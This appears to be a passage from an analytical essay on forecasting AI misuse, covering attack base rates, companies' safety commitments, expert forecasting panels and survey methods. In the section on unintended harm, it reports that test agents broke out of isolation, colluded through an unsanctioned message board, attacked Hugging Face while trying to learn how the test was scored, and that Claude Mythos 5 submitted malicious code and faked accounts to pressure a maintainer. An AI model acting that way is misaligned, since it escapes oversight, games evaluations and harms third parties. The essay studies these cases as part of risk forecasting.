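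Base rates have failed badly in at least one comparable case. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, report that Mexican cartels made 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. A forecast for 2021 based on the 2020 figure would have been too low by a factor of 21. Extrapolating the yearly increase would have worked better, at least at first. Adding the 2021 increase to that year's total gives 209 for 2022, close to the actual 233, but the same method gives only 359 for 2023, when the cartels were on course for about 520.

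The cartels already used violence for a living, so their drones show how quickly motivated groups adopt a new weapon, but not that a new weapon creates motivated people. To judge how often people without special skills would attack, a forecaster can look at violence that almost any adult could already commit, such as driving a car into a crowd. The 48 incidents of political violence in 2019 occurred in a country with about 260 million adults, a rate of roughly one for every five million. That is lower than the estimated rate among people able to make a biological weapon, which was one for every two million. On this evidence, ordinary members of the public would not attack at a higher rate per person than scientists.

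People who seek out a dangerous capability are not typical members of the public, and a rate based on political violence leaves out attackers with other motives. The number of able people could also grow far beyond 1.5 million. If AI gave 100 million people the ability, an annual rate of one attack for every two million of them would mean 50 attacks a year. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as betting that attacks won't begin as soon as they become widely possible, while warning that the risk adds up over millions of people and several years. A low base rate is consistent with that warning because the number of attacks also depends on how many people can carry one out.

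AI could also raise the share of willing people who act, by reducing the effort required. People given a chatbot used it for trivial tasks far more often than people who only imagined the tasks, and something similar may be true of harmful uses. A rough estimate can assume that a tool shifts behavior by 0.36 standard deviations, as the treatments that Webb and Sheeran reviewed did. If the tendency to act follows a bell curve, this shift would raise the share of people who commit a rare act from one in 100,000 to five in 100,000. A fivefold increase is a crude but defensible allowance, and it raises the top of the range for 1.5 million people from 5 attacks a year to about 25.

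There is evidence against assuming a larger jump. In the Active Site trial, AI did not help novices do the laboratory work, although newer models may. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and their chance of success, but say they are judging the direction of the change, not its size. Criminals who already have a cheap method that works have little reason to learn a new one. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that criminals' use of AI depends on outside factors such as cost as well as on model capabilities, and reports that few attackers were using it at the time.

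CivAI lists two attackers in 2025 who consulted AI, an Army veteran who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel and a 16-year-old who tried to stab border officers in Israel. Neither case shows whether the attacker would have acted without AI. To test whether a tool leads to more attacks, a forecaster needs the total number of attacks before and after it spreads, because the list of attackers who used it will grow even if it only replaces older methods.

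### Companies and governments

Public willingness to use a capability matters much less when only a few organizations can use it. A frontier AI company decides whether to release a model, and a government decides whether to put one into a weapon or surveillance system. Even a poll of 10,000 citizens measures approval among people who will not make either decision. The closest thing to a survey answer from the decision-makers is a public commitment, an organization's statement of what it intends to do.

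In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how 16 companies had followed up on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 specific actions and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each company had taken each action.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
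| Average of the 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average on securing model weights | 17% |

Anyone who steals an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero on securing their weights. Wang and colleagues note that the promise to secure weights was a poor fit for companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, which do not mainly develop large models. Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff.

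A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The average of 53% is therefore a minimum for what the companies did. The scores are more useful for ranking companies, though they partly measure openness. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places, and they include the largest companies, which have the most staff to write safety documents.

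Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what would count as meeting it. Ajzen and Fishbein give similar advice about survey questions. A promise to "empower" safety teams is as vague as a favorable attitude, and no one can tell whether a company has kept it. A promise not to release a model that fails a named test by a named date would be much easier to check, and would probably be a better forecast of what the company will do.

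In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Applying the standards delayed a release by weeks, which is stronger evidence than any written promise that OpenAI will sometimes follow its rules against its own interests.

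Anthropic's standard was less firm. The company sorts its models into safety levels and had promised to define the protections for level 4 by the time a model reached level 3. According to Transformer, it had still not formally defined them when it launched Claude Opus 4.6 with level 3 protections in early 2026. Anthropic said the model did not need level 4 protections, but admitted that it was unsure how test results translate into real-world help for an attacker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies had earlier released new models with extra safeguards when tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A forecaster would have been right to expect a release with more conditions attached, rather than assume that a worrying result would stop it.

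There are too few of these cases to estimate a rate. It would help to know how often models fell short of a company's standard in its own tests, and what share of those models the company released unchanged, released with new protections, or held back. Outsiders usually learn of a failed test only if the company or a journalist reveals it.

Governments can also depart quickly from stated policy. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes a June executive order that asked companies to voluntarily give the US government early access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. The order alone would have suggested that the government would not block a model.

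War may widen the gap between what governments say and do. Kempkey and colleagues argue that conflicts outside the great powers could push armies to deploy AI systems before they are reliable, because time is short and the enemy may deploy first. They call this the most speculative part of their analysis, and add that commanders may still prefer a predictable weapon to a fast one. A government that promises in peacetime to keep humans in control may face different conditions when it decides whether to deploy.

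### Harm that nobody intended

All four factors in the product apply only if somebody wants to do harm. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), the evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

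Even if everyone had answered honestly, a survey of OpenAI's staff beforehand would have found nobody who intended to attack Hugging Face. The forecast needs a separate term for unintended harm, equal to the number of times organizations run powerful agents multiplied by the chance that a run goes wrong. Intentions affect that chance only indirectly, through decisions such as how much to spend on isolating the agents.

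Asking staff what they expected might have worked better. "How likely is it that an agent will break out of one of our tests this year?" would measure a behavioral expectation, though about a system rather than the respondent. The value of the answers depends on whether anyone saw the danger coming. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If that is right, some employees could have given a useful probability.

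Two incidents in the same month suggest that the chance is not negligible. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. A forecaster would also need to know how many similar tests had no such incidents to estimate a rate.

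### How expert panels have scored

A forecaster can ask specialists what will happen instead of asking people what they will do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group, has run several such panels, usually comparing experts in a field with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its 2022 tournament asked 169 participants about threats to humanity, and 38 of the 172 questions now have answers.

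The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and that members of the public did far worse, with an average score that would have put them at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasts of serious misuse have the same weakness, because predicting "no attack this year" scores very well until an attack happens.

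Forecasting panels have underestimated how fast AI would advance and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test? | After 2030 | By April 2025 |
| Will AI reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Yes, July 2025 |
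| How long a software task will AI complete with 80% success by the end of 2026? | 3.4 hours (experts) | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| What share of novices with AI will complete three laboratory tasks? | 27% | 5% |
| What share with only the internet will? | 12% | 7% |

The virology forecast comes from *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* and the software forecast from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the second survey, the experts expected the longest task to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours over about eight months, and most of that growth had happened before the survey closed.

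Enthusiasts made some of the same errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored 421 people, most of whom followed AI closely and expected rapid progress. Their median forecasts for test scores were mostly close, but they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse to "high", which it did. They also expected three leading AI companies to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the true figure was $30.4 billion.

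The laboratory forecasts are the most relevant to misuse because they concern what people can do with AI. Superforecasters were closest, predicting that 16% of the novices with AI would succeed, and virologists were furthest off, predicting 40%. The groups were small, so the ranking could be partly luck. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, deliberate or accidental, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but a quarter said 0.005% or less and another quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

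Their answers to a follow-up question suggest they did not see laboratory skill as the main obstacle. If a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, their median risk estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If they had thought all the risk came from novices who lacked skill, the estimate should have risen fivefold, to 1.5%. The smaller increase is consistent with a belief that novices account for about a third of the risk, and skilled attackers and accidents for the rest.

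No one will soon learn whether the 0.3% forecast is right, because a decade without such an outbreak would be 97% likely if the true risk were 0.3% a year and still 86% likely if it were 1.5%. Forecasters' accuracy on shorter-term questions doesn't resolve this either, since short-term accuracy in the 2022 tournament did not correlate with views on long-term risk. A panel's forecast of a rare attack is therefore most useful when it lists the factors behind it, so that others can check those for which there is evidence.

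AI systems may soon make such panels cheaper. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several automated systems have probably caught up with superforecasters on its test. *AI forecasting in 2026* is more cautious and cites another leaderboard where professional forecasters are still ahead of individual AI systems. The early ForecastBench results come from questions that resolve within days or weeks, unlike a question about a once-in-a-century attack.

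### Asking people what others will do

People may know more about those around them than they reveal about themselves. *Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) tested whether American voters' expectations about who would win their state predicted presidential results better than their own voting plans did. In surveys covering 345 state races between 1952 and 2008, the candidate most respondents expected to win did so in 279 races (81%), while the candidate most planned to vote for won in 239 (69%). When these were different candidates, the expected winner won about three times in four.

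Asking people who would win predicted state election results better than asking how they would vote, mainly because each state's sample was tiny, averaging 38 people, and a respondent who guesses the winner draws on the plans of friends and family. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that people answer as if they had polled 20 of their friends. Asking who would win worked even with unrepresentative samples, because a Republican and a Democrat can agree on who is ahead. Changes of mind before election day do not explain the difference, since even the votes respondents reported after the elections picked the winner in only 70% of the races.

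They suggest that market researchers could use the same question about people respondents know, and it seems well suited to payment apps and chatbots, whose users are easy to see. For misuse, its usefulness depends on how common and how visible the act is. If 1,000 respondents each know about 20 people well, they can report on up to 20,000 people. If 1% of people commit an act, such as making a deepfake, about 200 of those 20,000 would be offenders. If one person in a million commits it, there would be only about a one in 50 chance that any respondent knew an offender, while the number of careless answers would stay the same.

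Friends can also misjudge one another, as the University of Chicago students may have misjudged their classmates' use of AI. Offenders who fear prison will hide more than students do, and respondents may not want to say that they suspect a friend.

Asking people to predict what others will do may be more useful inside organizations. Employees of an AI company know whether colleagues take a safety standard seriously, whether managers have overruled a test before and how much a competitor's launch worries them. They could use that knowledge to answer "Will your company release its next model if it fails the test?" without confessing to anything themselves. Companies release models several times a year, so a forecaster could score the answers within months. This would work only if staff believed that their employer would not see their answers.
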